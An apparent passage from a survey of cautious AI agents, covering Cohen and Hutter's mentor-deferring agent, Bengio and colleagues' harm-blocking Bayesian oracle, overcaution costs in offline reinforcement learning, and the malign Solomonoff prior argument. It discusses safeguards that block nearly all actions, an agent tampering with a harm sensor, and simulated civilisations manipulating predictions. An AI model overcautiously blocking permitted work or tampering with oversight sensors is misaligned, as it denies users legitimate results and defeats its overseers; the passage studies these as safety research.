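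where $M^\beta$ is the set of models it has taken. The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. It does this when it estimates that the mentor might earn much more than the pessimistic policy, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

The main safety result concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. The designers need not know how to describe $E$, as long as programs in the agent's model class can detect it. That class then includes a "doom" model, which matches the true world until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward ever after. Until $E$ happens, the record cannot distinguish the two models, so the ratio $c$ of the doom model's weight to the true model's never changes. If the doom model is in the set, any policy that causes $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or asks the mentor. The probability that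 the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where $w$ is the true model's prior weight. If $c$ and $w$ are both one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires the set to hold all but a hundred-millionth of the posterior weight. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone at first, and the agent could then use the resulting posterior as its prior. If that raised $w$ to one half, the set could leave out five millionths of the weight.

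Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar set to decide whether to block an action. They rank the models by posterior weight and include each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all models above it. If $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for every action $a$,

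$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau)$$

where $\tau^*$ is the true model and $I^\alpha$ is the set. The proof resembles the betting argument for testing on fresh data. One divided by the true model's posterior weight does not rise on average, so it has at most a probability of $\delta$ of ever growing by a factor of $1/\delta$. Otherwise the true model's weight stays above $\alpha$, which keeps it in the set, and the highest estimate of harm must be at least as high as the true one.

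Suppose three models have posterior weights of 60%, 39% and 1%, and estimate the probability of harm at 0.1%, 0.2% and 50%. The weighted average is about 0.6%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the set excludes the 1% model and the bound is 0.2%. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the set includes it and the bound rises to 50%. For 95% confidence, $\alpha = 0.05$ is never small enough, and $\alpha = 0.005$ is small enough only if the true model had more than 10% of the prior weight. If 1,000 candidates share the prior equally, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, so a larger search needs a smaller, more cautious $\alpha$.

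### Whether the right model is in the set

Jin and colleagues' guarantee needs no prior, but it holds only if the margin covers the real error. Designers often estimate that error from disagreement among several models. The estimate can be too low when the models learned the same mistake from the same record, since they may then agree closely on a wrong answer.

The other two guarantees require the true model to be in the set of candidates from the start. Suppose 70% of rail deliveries would be late. The most pessimistic of A, B and C gives a late delivery only a 40% chance, and no amount of road data would reveal the error. The harm bound could still hold without the true model if another model in the set overestimated the danger, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

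Cohen and Hutter can include every computable world model, which makes the assumption much weaker but the calculation intractable. A practical search has only the candidates it has found. If it uses earlier scores to generate a new candidate, the designers also cannot give that candidate an ordinary prior weight and then count the record behind those scores as evidence for it.

Even if the true model is among the candidates, another model may fit the record just as well. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm happens with a theory of when a sensor records harm. The evidence cannot separate the two theories as long as the sensor works. If the sensor fails, the data favour the theory about the sensor. With a small enough $\alpha$, the cautious set will probably contain both theories until the sensor fails. An agent could therefore avoid tampering with the sensor if the theory of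 real harm counts tampering as harmful.

### How much caution costs

A cautious agent may give up large gains to avoid dangers that do not exist. Jin and colleagues answer part of this objection by proving that, when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee than their cautious method with the same data. The comparison ignores factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The proof also does not show whether a less cautious agent would do better on average.

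Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. But the proof puts no limit on how long this takes, and the rule against unprecedented events applies to good ones as well as bad. The first rail delivery is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave it to the mentor.

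Bengio and colleagues measured overcaution in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories. An action with too high a reward caused an explosion, which ended the game. With a very small $\alpha$, the safeguard blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely triggered an explosion but earned little. Explosions were frequent with $\alpha$ near 1, because the safeguard blocked few actions. At values in between, the safeguard performed about as well as averaging. A 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ below 0.00005, at the cautious end of the range. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem.

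*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tested averaging on a two-armed slot machine. The record covered only one arm, which paid out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chose that arm. An agent trained to do well on average across plausible models tried the other arm and then kept the better one. It did slightly worse than the cautious agent when the other arm was worse, and much better when the other arm was better.

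Suppose an agent spends ten of its 100 pulls on the new arm before deciding. If that arm pays out 90% of the time, the agent wins about 90 times instead of 50. If it pays out 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times.

On 33 benchmark datasets, Ni and colleagues' full method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven of them. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or was of medium quality and covered a moderate range of actions. The method is still somewhat cautious, because it stops a simulated future when the models' predictions become too uncertain.

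The same approach would favour a trial of rail, unless one bad delivery could cause irreversible harm. Twenty deliveries would usually distinguish C's 60% from B's 90%. If C is right, only about four more deliveries would be late during the trial than if they had gone by road.

### The malign prior argument

The Solomonoff prior comes close to including every possible model. It covers all computer programs that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Nobody can compute it, but it serves as a theoretical standard for ideal prediction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the prior may be "malign". Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument, which has these premises:

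1. A short program describes a universe with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves.
2. A civilisation there gains enormous computing power and wants to influence other universes.
3. It works out where people use the prior for important decisions, and simulates what they have observed.
4. Its simulations match the real observations until an important moment, then change in a way that serves its goals.

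A program that runs this universe and outputs the observations from one simulation would predict the past perfectly, so a backtest could not reject it. The prediction might matter a great deal. For example, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people using such a predictor to learn what someone in a sealed room will write after a year of thought.

The argument depends on whether this program is short enough to have much weight. It describes another universe and the location of a simulation within it, while a more ordinary program describes the laws of our universe and the predictor's location. If this program is 20 bits longer than the ordinary one, it has about a millionth of the weight.

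Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* how the rival could save bits. The civilisation would simulate only places where important decisions occur, and these places may be easier to specify than one planet among all the places in our universe. In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai adds that the civilisation could run a trillion simulations, each with about as much weight as the real planet.

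Wyeth originally objected that if the prior assigns a high probability to being in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously instead of calling it an attack. Wyeth now thinks the prior itself is flawed because it leaves out the assumption that the predictor is a physical part of the world. Without that assumption, the predictor's location on an inhabited planet takes extra bits to explain.

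Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Life would have to evolve quickly, because specifying a very late time takes many bits. The civilisation would have to care about other universes and might need to coordinate with rivals. The hypothesis should also lose weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. Wei Dai replies that the simulators could keep restarting from an unaltered copy, which would preserve their weight. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

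One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. This would make prediction computable and still limit its total error. Another commenter objects that limiting total error does not prevent one badly timed mistake. For example, a predictor under the 10-bit limit for 1,000 models could still give a probability of one in a thousand to something that then happens.

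The argument concerns a search over all programs, including ones that simulate whole universes, so it gives little reason to expect hidden civilisations among a thousand ordinary forecasting programs. But it does show a weakness in worst-case rules. A model with 1% of the weight can change an averaged probability by at most one percentage point, but under a worst-case rule it could block an action by itself if it were in the set.
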